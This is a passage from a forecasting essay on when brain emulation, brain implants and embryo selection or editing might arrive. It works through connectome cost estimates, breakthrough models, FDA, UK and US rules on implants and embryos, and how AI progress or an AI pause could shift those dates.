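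*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks Wellcome's estimate down by step. Andrew Payne works at E11 Bio, the non-profit that developed the barcodes. He expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs tenfold and better software to cut tracing costs 10- to 100-fold. The table applies the 80-fold saving first alone and then with the savings Payne hopes for.

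| Step | Wellcome's estimate | With 80 times less proofreading | With cheaper imaging and tracing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| Aligning and tracing by software | $800 million | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $88–263 million | $88–263 million |
| Total | $8.1–22.1 billion | $1.2–1.4 billion | $126–373 million |

Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the last column better than his $100 million figure. He expects later connectomes to cost tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be in place.

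### Why an 80-fold saving is worth less than 33 years

At the historical rate of decline, the cost of mapping a neuron takes about 33 years to fall 80-fold. A sudden fall of that size would not necessarily justify making the forecast date for a human connectome 33 years earlier.

But proofreading is only part of the cost. Imaging and tracing cost as much as before, so the total in the third column of the table falls by a factor of only 7 to 16, equal to 14 to 21 years of progress at the historical rate. The cost per neuron fell to $100 partly because software took over manual work, so anyone who extends the trend already expects more such software. PATHFINDER should move her date only to the extent that it exceeds that expectation.

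The saving is also measured against a price that nobody has paid. Schons elsewhere puts the cost of proofreading in rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse brain. After an 80-fold cut, it would still cost $875 million.

Mapping a whole mouse brain would still take a lot of human work, judging by Google's own figures. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neurons reduced its errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the total before that improvement was about 3,600 person-years. Schons quotes a speed for PATHFINDER of 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, the total for a brain of 500 cubic millimetres is nearly the same.

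That is about 28 times less than Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, so the 80-fold figure probably starts from a higher estimate. At the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year that Wellcome's figures imply, the remaining work would cost roughly $250 million to $750 million. Schons's budget therefore requires another large improvement, and he does assume that proofreading will soon be almost fully automatic. Januszewski and Rieger say that checking by experts is the most time-consuming step and that whole mammalian brains are "far out of reach".

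Savings on finished maps have been more modest. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained software on people's corrections to the male fly's connectome. In one kind of checking, the software would have delivered 90% of the benefit at 80% lower cost. In another test, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, and raised the completeness of the wiring by 1.3 percentage points. A fly is an easier subject than a mouse, but these gains come from work on a whole nervous system rather than from a projection.

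### Breakthroughs as jumps

If most progress comes from occasional breakthroughs, a smooth trend makes it look more predictable than it is. In an invented version of the neuron-mapping example, the cost stays flat until a breakthrough cuts it tenfold. Each year has the same chance of a breakthrough, and the average gap between breakthroughs is 17 years, which matches the historical rate. Getting from $100 per neuron in 2024 to one cent takes four breakthroughs.

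The median date for the fourth is 2087, and the interquartile range is 2067 to 2112. The chance of having reached one cent is 16% in 2060 and 84% in 2125. In the earlier model with yearly shocks, the chance was 16% in 2076 and 84% in 2120. The average speed is the same in both models, but the range between those two dates is now about 50% wider.

In this example, there is a 31% chance of no breakthrough for twenty years and a 12% chance of two or more within ten. Observers would probably conclude that the field had stalled in the first case and taken off in the second, but luck alone could produce either. The three tools for the mouse brain came close together, and it is hard to tell whether breakthroughs have become more frequent or these three happened to cluster by chance.

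Funding may raise the chance of a breakthrough. If it doubled the yearly chance here, the median would move from 2087 to 2055, a far bigger change than extra microscopes could bring. Nobody has measured funding's effect on that chance, though, and spending on the wrong method produces nothing, as happened with the worm laboratory's computer.

### The obstacle behind the obstacle

In Sandberg's main model, hardware or neuroscience arrives last in 92% of the runs that succeed, so even free and instant scanning would not change the date of emulation in those runs.

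Even within scanning, cheaper proofreading makes other problems matter more. Payne says that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, ten times Schons's entire budget, so computers would have to compress the images as they arrive. Damaged tissue is another problem. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) write in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that lost slices break a dataset into separate chunks, and that nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

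Barcodes could help here, because software can match labels on either side of a gap. In the team's pilot, software using barcodes traced labelled neurons about eight times as far before making an error. The pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 1/50,000 of the whole, and one cell in five shared its barcode with another. Payne predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be ready in five years if the volume grew tenfold each year. At that rate, a 50,000-fold increase takes just under five years, but if the volume only triples each year, it takes about ten. Readers can check which rate is closer from the volumes E11 Bio publishes.

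Schons multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000 and estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. His forecast that a human emulation will be possible for tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s therefore depends on further savings that nobody has yet achieved.

Forty years after the roundworm's wiring diagram was completed, researchers still have no convincing emulation of the worm, so a finished map may not lead quickly to an emulation. Seung points out that the original diagram did not show whether each connection excites or quiets the next neuron. Researchers also need a model of how each neuron responds, and the worm's neurons are harder to measure than a mouse's. According to Schons, the best recordings still capture fewer than a third of the worm's neurons while it moves freely.

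Seung is more hopeful about humans. The worm's 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons needs its own model. Human neurons vastly outnumber their types, and if all neurons of a type behave alike, researchers could study a few examples and apply the results to millions of others. In that case, the worm is an unusually hard place to start, and the long delay in modeling it is a poor guide to the delay after the first human connectome. But if the chemical signals that bypass the worm's wiring matter as much in humans, cheaper maps will bring researchers to the same obstacle sooner.

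## Regulation and public acceptance

A company with enough money and a working method may still need permission to use it on people. Implants have to pass an approval system designed for patients, many countries prohibit embryo editing outright, and hardly any law deals with emulation. Regulation can also delay some milestones more than others, since a ban that barely delays a first demonstration can put off wide use for decades.

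### How an implant reaches the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class determines its route to market, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. A lasting brain implant would normally fall into the highest class, so its maker would have to prove that it is safe and effective. Precision's film took a quicker route for stays of up to 30 days, in which the company only had to show that the film was similar enough to products already on sale.

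| Step | What the company needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for a first trial | Laboratory and animal tests | The FDA has 30 days to answer |
| First trial | Signs from a few patients that the device is safe and can work | Almost three years for Neuralink, from its first implant to permission for a pivotal trial |
| Pivotal trial | Results from more patients, on measures chosen in advance | Depends on recruitment and follow-up |
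| Approval | Full trial results and manufacturing details | 180 days by rule, longer if the FDA asks for more data |

The FDA permits a trial by granting an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers use an unapproved device to collect evidence about it. A company can ask the agency for comments on its plans before it applies, as FDA staff explained in a webinar. *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) contains the agency's recommendations for both kinds of trial.

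The official deadlines for regulatory review add up to seven months, but the trials take years. Neuralink received permission for its first human trial in May 2023 and for its pivotal trial three and a half years later. If the pivotal trial takes three years and the review takes one, the company could start selling its implant to ALS patients around the end of 2030.

Such an approval would not cover healthy people, because the FDA approves a device for a stated use and weighs its risks against the benefits for the intended users. In its webinar, the agency defined implanted interfaces as devices that restore lost movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputation. The chance to restore someone's speech may justify a risk of bleeding in the brain that would be unacceptable for a person who can already speak.

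US law allows devices for healthy people, and the FDA has approved breast implants for purely cosmetic use. Their makers could easily show that the implants change a woman's shape, but nobody has shown that a brain implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. A company would have to demonstrate some such benefit in a new trial, and an ethics committee would first have to agree that the risk to volunteers was reasonable.

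A few healthy people might get brain implants years before regulators approve any for healthy users. Once a device is approved for one condition, American doctors may use it to treat others, although its maker may not advertise those uses. It is unclear whether doctors may also implant it in someone who has no condition at all, and a surgeon who did so could face a ruinous lawsuit.

### China's support in 2025 and 2026

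In August 2025, several Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that aim for key technical breakthroughs in brain-computer interfaces by 2027, according to Xinhua's *China aims to achieve breakthroughs in brain-computer interface technology by 2027* (2025). The guidelines also set a goal of two or three globally influential companies by 2030, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries*. Li's *China eyes 2027 BCI breakthrough* lists the medical products regulator among the issuers, so the agency that approves implants has also signed a plan to promote them.

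In 2026 China's support became more concrete. The regulator registered the NEO device in March, the same month the government made brain-computer interfaces a core future industry in its new five-year plan, alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Doctors had implanted another device, Beinao No. 1, in 16 people by July, and hospitals across the country may begin piloting it in 2027, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Beinao No.1 BCI System Completes 16 Implantations* (2026). China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026) reports that Shanghai wants its industry cluster to have ten leading companies and five to ten products by 2030.

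None of these plans gives healthy people access to implants. Shanghai could meet its target with ten medical products. A Chinese expert quoted in Reuters' *China could see widespread use of brain-computer tech in 3-5 years* (2026) expects "practical public use" between 2029 and 2031, but that could mean routine treatment in ordinary hospitals. The support is a good reason to expect more patients with implants by 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect enhancement sooner.

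### Choosing embryos in America and Britain

No US federal law stops a clinic from ranking embryos by polygenic score, even for intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in January 2026 that clinics should offer such tests only in supervised research, but it cannot forbid them.

In Britain the same tests are unlawful. Peter Thompson, who runs the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that the law lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, and ranking by polygenic score fits none of them. A clinic may test for a serious disease only when an embryo is at particular risk of it, usually because the family carries a known variant. According to the NHS Genomics Education Programme, clinics that offered polygenic tests could lose their licences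 and face criminal charges.

BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* describes how some British couples get around the ban by sending their embryos' genetic data to American companies. Herasight confirmed to Femtech World that it has worked with couples at UK clinics. There is no suggestion that the company broke any rules. Thompson warns that a British clinician who knowingly acts on the results breaks the law, and that patients have no automatic right to the raw data.

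A clinic cannot easily find out why a couple prefers one embryo. Cristina Hickman, the embryologist who raised the problem with the HFEA, doubts that a judge would make a woman accept embryo number three when she had asked for number one. The British ban probably keeps the number of selected children low, but not at zero. The HFEA considers parts of the law outdated, but only Parliament can change it.

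### The American budget clause on embryo editing

Editing an embryo to make a baby is illegal in the United States because of a clause that Congress has to keep renewing. Normally, researchers may begin a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives their application, unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application that involves a heritable change to a human embryo. Under the 2026 version, in *H.R. 5371*, any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin.

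The clause expires with the budget that contains it. In 2019 the chairman of a House subcommittee removed it from the next year's bill, then agreed to restore it after colleagues objected, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). He had come to see the clause as a safeguard until other committees could write a proper law.

At the end of November 2026, Congress had enacted none of the budget bills for the new fiscal year, and the government was running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). A July draft of the temporary measure kept the FDA's funding under the 2026 conditions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The full-year bill that the House passed in June repeats the clause (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). A member of the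 Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, expects another temporary measure to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

The clause will probably survive this round, but a forecaster who expects it to last until 2055 is assuming almost thirty more renewals. If Congress had a 5% chance of dropping it each year, the chance that it would be gone within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and within thirty years it would be 79%. These are only the chances that the FDA could begin reviewing applications. It could still reject them all, and a birth would then remain illegal.

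Companies such as Preventive can meanwhile do the laboratory work. Another company, Origin Genomics in New York, tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin aims to prevent inherited diseases, not to raise intelligence. For security reasons, its chief executive asked NPR not to reveal the laboratory's exact location.

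### Seventy national bans and a call for a moratorium

Laws in 70 countries ban heritable editing, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). The United Nations has 193 members, so most countries apparently have no such law. Some of these countries restrict editing in other ways, and many have no laboratory that could do it.

In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a worldwide ten-year pause on editing the human germline (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their members include companies that edit the cells of existing patients, and a disaster with an edited baby could damage that business too. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force and is meant as guidance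 for legislatures.

The three organisations repeated their position in November 2025, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, after reports that companies were trying to make heritable editing acceptable. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for waiting because medical need is lacking, safety is unproven, and questions of ethics and governance are unsettled. One safety problem it describes is mosaicism, in which an edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells.

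A ten-year pause from May 2025 would end in 2035, about twenty years before Visscher and colleagues think editing many genes might become possible. It could still push that date back, because doctors would presumably correct single disease genes before attempting hundreds of changes, and a pause would make them wait longer to learn from the first children with those corrections.

### He Jiankui and the first edited babies

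In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003, and most scientists thought it far too dangerous. A forecaster in 2017 who expected researchers to follow the rules would have put the first edited baby many years away, but one determined researcher with access to fertility patients was enough.

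Within four months, leading scientists had asked governments to promise not to approve any such use until certain conditions were met, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. No other team is known to have produced an edited child since.

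The punishment probably deterred some researchers, but it is hard to say how much it slowed the field, because the technique was also poor. In several studies, the version of CRISPR that He used made large unintended changes to embryos and sometimes removed an entire chromosome. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told CNN that she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier. The laws were still strict, but two new studies of base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, made her think it might become possible.

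He Jiankui's experiment is good evidence that a rule can fail to prevent a first demonstration. It is weaker evidence about enhancement, since he tried to change one gene for a medical purpose. Someone who wanted to raise intelligence would have to make many more edits and involve more collaborators, who might refuse or report the work.

### The few rules that affect emulation

Hardly any law mentions brain emulation, so other rules would matter more, such as those on the animal research it depends on. In June 2026 a House committee approved a ban on National Institutes of Health funding for dog and cat research that involves more than slight pain, with some exceptions (Cobb, 2026, *Animal Research Restrictions in House FY 2027 Labor-HHS Appropriation Bill*). Emulation researchers mostly use worms, flies, fish and mice, so this ban would barely affect them. A similar ban covering mice would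 remove the main step between emulating small brains and emulating human ones.

A human scan would also need a donated brain in excellent condition. Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes once blood stops flowing, and doctors generally cannot preserve a donor's brain until the donor is legally dead. If that delay destroys details an emulation needs, the date of the first human emulation could depend partly on laws about donation and assisted dying.

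The legal status of an emulated mind could change the date of wide use by many years, though it would not change the date of the first human emulation. If courts treat an emulation as software, its owner can run thousands of copies as workers. If they treat it as a person, the owner might need its consent to copy, pause or delete it, and might have to pay it. No court has had to decide this, so forecasters have no past rulings to go by.

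### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation that is the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers products from design to disposal and addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments, but it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. Smedley (2025) writes that it came into force on 12 November, which in practice means that governments should consider it and report on what they have done.

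The recommendation cannot stop anyone from selling an implant, so it would affect timelines mainly through national laws that copy it. Those laws could lengthen or shorten timelines. For example, strict rules on brain data might make a consumer device more expensive to launch, but might also reassure buyers who would otherwise refuse it.

### Whether the most permissive country sets the date

Because laws differ so much, one argument holds that the most permissive country with the necessary skills decides when a technology is first used, while the largest markets decide when its use becomes wide. For each country, first use has to wait for both the technology and permission. The world's first use comes in whichever country gets there earliest:

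*T*first = the smallest value, over all countries, of max(*T*ready, *T*allowed)

Suppose four countries could all offer a procedure, and each has a 20% chance of allowing it by 2040. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If all four follow the same international advice, the chance stays at 20%. Scandals and calls for moratoriums influence many governments at once, so the true figure is probably between these two.

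Embryo selection fits the argument fairly well. Companies sell it in America, and a British couple can buy it there despite the ban at home. But although embryo selection is legal in America and the market is huge, it is still far from common there, because most couples conceive without IVF and few can afford a service that costs up to $50,000.

To develop brain implants, countries need skills as well as lenient rules. China was the first to approve a lasting implant, but American companies have built faster ones under a stricter regulator. In 2014 Phil Kennedy, a healthy American neurologist, went to Belize to have electrodes put into his own brain, after the FDA had stopped him from implanting more patients. He temporarily lost his speech and later had most of the hardware taken out. This was arguably the first use of such an implant in a healthy person, but it did not lead to a market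 for the surgery.

He Jiankui's case supports only part of the argument. Weak enforcement mattered more than the laws themselves. China's laws were not permissive, so a forecaster who ranked countries by their laws would have focused on the wrong countries.

Of the three technologies, brain emulation may be the best suited to avoiding restrictive national laws, since a company could run its software in a country that allows it and sell the work to customers elsewhere. Large countries could still refuse to buy that work or to recognise the company's contracts.

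Critics of the argument can also point to restraints other than law. No scientific journal published He's account of the births, which made it harder for others to check or build on his work. Insurers seldom pay for elective surgery, and a hospital worried about its reputation can refuse to perform a legal operation. Researchers in permissive countries face these pressures too, because they want international careers. But professional disapproval may have little effect once a company can sell directly to customers. American parents, for example, buy embryo rankings against the advice of the country's main reproductive medicine society.

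Countries with large markets can also refuse evidence from abroad. The House committee responsible for the FDA's budget wants to stop the agency from considering early drug-trial data from China, Newberger and colleagues report. The proposal covers drugs and biological products, not implants, so a company that tested a gene therapy for cognition in China might have to repeat its first trials elsewhere. The same committee wants the FDA to try a system like Australia's, in which researchers notify the regulator of a low-risk trial instead of waiting for its permission, as the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology also notes. A country with permissive rules can therefore make a technology arrive sooner in other countries by leading its rivals to relax theirs.

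### Putting a rule change into a forecast

A forecaster can treat a possible rule as a delay if she expects governments to lift it, or as a separate scenario if it might be permanent. Suppose she would give a technology a 35% chance of arriving by 2040, 60% by 2050 and 90% of ever arriving if there were no new rules. She also sees a 30% chance that governments will stop the research.

| Assumption about the rule | Chance by 2050 | Chance of ever arriving |
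|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | 90% |
| 30% chance of a ten-year halt | 52.5% | 90% |
| 30% chance of a permanent, fully effective ban | 42% | 63% |

With a ten-year halt, the technology would be only as advanced in 2050 as it would otherwise have been in 2040, so its chance of arriving by 2050 in that branch is 35%. The average across both branches is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35%, or 52.5%. A permanent ban reduces the chance in its branch to zero and raises the overall probability that the technology never arrives from 10% to 37%. Modelling the ban as an average delay of a few years would leave out that increase.

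A rule that forbids only the use of a technology lets research continue, so it causes a delay only if the technology is ready before the rule ends. A ban that ends in 2035 would delay a technology that is ready in 2030 by five years, but would not delay one that is ready in 2055.

The forecaster also has to estimate how well a ban would prevent her particular milestone. She might reasonably put the chance of wide use under a permanent ban close to zero, but He's experiment suggests a higher figure for a first demonstration. If she thinks a ban would halve the usual chance of a demonstration, the ban scenario adds 0.3 × 30%, or 9 percentage points, which raises the chance of a demonstration by 2050 from 42% to 51%.

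## Progress in AI as a common influence on all three paths

Progress in AI can change the dates for all three paths at once, whereas a law on embryo editing would not affect brain implants. AI can speed up the research, but it also competes for the same money and people. It can make enhancement more or less attractive. If companies or governments pause AI development, the other paths get more time. Of these effects, only the speed-up has good evidence, and that evidence is mostly about work people do at a computer.

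"Advanced AI" here means AI that can do the intellectual part of research at least as well as the best human experts.

### How much faster research could go

Software already traces neurons that people used to trace by hand, and it turns activity in the motor cortex into text. The clearest estimate of how much AI speeds up a whole field is for AI development itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

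That figure doesn't apply to neuroscience or genetics, where much of the work is physical. Suppose a ten-year project is half computer work and half laboratory work. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the project takes five and a half years. Making it a thousand times faster saves only about another six months. To shorten the project further, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments, for example by choosing them better.

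The physical part is very different for each path. Suppose advanced AI arrived in 2030 and solved every design problem within a year. A child from an embryo edited in 2031 would still not turn 20 until about 2052. An implant could show a benefit in a healthy volunteer within months of surgery, but a three-year trial and a one-year review would keep it off the market until about 2035. Emulation requires neither a childhood nor years of follow-up in patients, so AI could bring it forward the most, though people who have studied the question disagree about how much.

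### Emulation after advanced AI

One view comes from a 2026 memo on whether emulation could help people manage the arrival of advanced AI. Its author thinks human emulation is decades away without such AI, but might follow it by a year or so. Superintelligent AI would make tracing neurons and designing experiments almost free. Three physical jobs would remain:

- *Learning how neurons change.* A laboratory would grow neurons, stimulate them and examine their molecules. The cells take one to three months to mature, and examining one destroys it, so each cell gives a reading at only one moment.
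- *Testing on mice.* Researchers would scan at least one whole mouse brain and check that the emulation behaves correctly. Even if they could try again every two months, this would take several months.
- *Scanning a human brain.* Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and somebody has to build thousands of microscopes.

The author estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion, but thinks it could easily take more than a year. These figures are close to a minimum, so quoting "one year after advanced AI" as a central forecast misreads them.

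Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, each of which can fail. He adds that an accurate model may turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. According to the memo, current methods can read four to six labels in one pass over the tissue and up to about 20 with repeated staining. At five labels per pass, 200 labels would take 40 passes, which the tissue might not survive.

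Both sides accept that physical work will remain, but they disagree about how many steps must be done in sequence and how often those steps fail. The table combines the memo's optimistic estimate of two months per attempt with invented step counts and success rates.

| Steps in sequence | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 1 year |
| 6 | 25% | 4 years |
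| 30 | 100% | 5 years |
| 30 | 50% | 10 years |

The two views also assume different conditions. Schons explains why recent AI progress does not make his dates too cautious, while the memo assumes superintelligent AI and a very large budget. Both could be right for a while if today's AI helps only a little and a much better system helps a lot.

The zebrafish project, which took five years and hundreds of attempts to record and scan one larva, offers a way to test them. If a team with better AI could record and scan another larva within a year, after a handful of attempts, the memo's short estimate would look more plausible. If AI traced the neurons in days but the team still ruined hundreds of samples, Schons would be right about which steps take the most time.

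Experiments on learning would help too. According to the memo, it is unclear whether researchers need a million measurements of individual neurons, which would cost about $100 million, or 100 million measurements, which would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. AI could reduce the number of measurements needed if it could predict, from a molecular simulation, how a connection will change in an experiment it has not seen, but nobody has shown that it can.

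AI could also make brain emulation arrive earlier by changing what researchers build. They could train the parts of a brain model for which they lack measurements until the whole model behaves correctly. One critic of emulation research warns that such a hybrid might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then drift, as learning rules that no human brain uses take over. Forecasters have to decide beforehand whether such a hybrid counts as an emulation.

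### Competition for money and people

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would fund the world's dedicated emulation research, at $30 million a year, for about 2,700 years.

The comparison shows what investors prefer, but it doesn't show that AI took the money from brain research. An investor who could not buy Anthropic's shares would probably have bought another company's shares instead of funding a map of a mouse brain. Some money also flows from AI into brain research and technology. Google developed one of the best neuron-tracing tools, and OpenAI's chief executive co-founded a brain-computer interface company.

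The argument that AI companies draw researchers away is stronger. A programmer who can train software to decode brain signals can also train language models, usually for more pay. Emulation is such a small field that losing a few dozen people would hurt it. But testing this argument would still require following researchers' careers and comparing how many leave for AI companies with how many enter brain research with money from AI.

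### Whether people would still want enhancement

Advanced AI could remove much of the commercial reason for emulation. The memo estimates that one early emulation would need about 20,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips used in AI data centres. At $2 per chip per hour, running it would cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, against about $200 for a senior professional. An AI system capable of making emulation possible would probably be cheaper than either the emulation or the professional.

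Competition from AI mainly affects how widely brain emulation is used. Companies will not run thousands of emulated workers if AI does the same work for a fraction of the price. Even if chips became ten times cheaper, an emulation would still cost at least $800 an hour to run. The first demonstration depends less on price, because some people want an emulation to study the brain or to survive their own deaths.

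Others may want enhancement more because AI is ahead, to keep up with it or keep control of it. Parents might pay to have a more intelligent child who can compete, or they might decide that intelligence will matter less when machines have plenty of it. There is little evidence either way. Schons is one example of someone whose motive has weakened. He took up emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI share human values, and AI's rapid progress has made him less certain that it will. He still wants emulations for medical research and for understanding the brain.

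AI could also make it more likely that a path is never completed, because people might lose interest in it for good or AI might do so much harm that the research stops. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future as early as 2027.

### What a pause would do

A slowdown in AI is now a real possibility. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September. Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues.

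A six-week pause in AI development would hardly affect paths that will take decades. A long pause would give emulation researchers more time before advanced AI arrives, but it would also delay the help that AI could give them. Suppose advanced AI would arrive in 2032 and lead to human emulation in 2035, while emulation without its help would take until 2075. A ten-year pause would move AI to 2042 and emulation to 2045. Emulation would arrive before AI only if the pause lasted more than 43 years.

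Embryo selection needs a shorter pause. One that held off advanced AI until 2050 would let some selected children grow up first.

The effects of a pause in AI development would depend largely on its terms. If governments limited only the largest new models, brain researchers could keep using the tools they have. Nobody has tried a long pause, so forecasters have no record of its effects.

### How uncertainty about AI enters these forecasts

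A path can succeed without advanced AI or with its help, and the earlier of the two dates counts:

*T* = min(*T*alone, *T*AI + *L*)

*T*alone is the date a path would succeed without advanced AI, *T*AI is the date advanced AI arrives, and *L* is the lag, or how long the path still takes after that. Suppose emulation would take until 2075 without advanced AI and the lag is five years. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, emulation follows in 2033. If it arrives in 2050, emulation follows in 2055. If it doesn't arrive until 2080, emulation comes first, in 2075.

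Forecasters' dates for major AI milestones span at least 23 years. Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, expect one milestone in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 for a different one.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
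| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |

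The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. A company could have superhuman AI researchers well before anyone sells a system that can do every office job, and before most of a panel agrees that such a system exists. But the different definitions don't explain the whole gap. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the condition in the last row will hold, which lowers the chance by 2039 from 25% to about 20%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give chances of 35% to 65% by the end of 2027 for a milestone that requires even more skill.

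Both forecasts may be far off. The panel answered before METR published its estimate. Lifland and colleagues say that estimate was the biggest reason for their new dates, and calculate that it implies AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the error highly preliminary. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all have shortened their estimates and that none seems especially reliable.

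The AI Futures Project's dates can change quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that one forecaster moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, another member gave that milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 20% chance of not arriving by January 2035. The project also said that month that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who uses them to estimate when brain emulation will arrive has to account separately for the chance of a pause.

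An emulation forecast that depends on AI can therefore change by decades within a month, even if neuroscientists learn nothing new in that time. Figures from Metaculus suggest that many early emulation dates depend on AI. Forecasters there gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. That forecast concerns only the order of events, so emulation could still arrive in 2035 if AI arrived in 2034. On a separate question, forecasters gave full human emulation a 25% chance by January 2042. If the same people had made both forecasts, at least 24 of those 25 percentage points would have to come from futures in which another form of digital intelligence arrived first. The two groups are not identical, but the gap is large enough that the inference probably holds.

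### A forecast with two humps

A single median can be badly misleading when a date depends on whether AI comes first. Suppose a forecaster sees an even chance that advanced AI will arrive early and speed up emulation. She expects emulation between 2030 and 2045 if it does, and between 2060 and 2100 if it does not, with every date within each range equally likely.

| Date | Chance that emulation has happened |
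|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% |
| Mid-2037 | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% |
| 2080 | 75% |
| 2100 | 100% |

Her cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2045 and stays there until 2060. Every date in between is therefore a median, even though she is certain that emulation will not arrive in those years. The average date, late 2058, also falls in this period. Her interquartile range, from mid-2037 to 2080, does not show that she has ruled out these 15 years.

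The median also depends heavily on the chance she gives to early AI. Raising that chance from 50% to 51% puts the median in late 2044, and lowering it to 49% puts it in late 2060. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so the 16-year difference is not meaningful.

She should publish the two branches separately. One has a 50% chance that AI comes early, with a median of mid-2037, and the other has a 50% chance that it does not, with a median of 2080. Readers who disagree with her about AI can then change the probabilities and keep the medians. News about AI would mostly change the probabilities, and a better map of a mouse brain would change the dates within each branch.

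The gap between early and late arrival dates in a forecast is rarely completely empty, because some early-AI futures involve long delays and some others go unexpectedly well. But the median can still fall where the forecaster considers arrival least likely. Metaculus' median and quartiles for brain emulation are consistent with either one broad peak or two separate ones.

### Why the three dates move together

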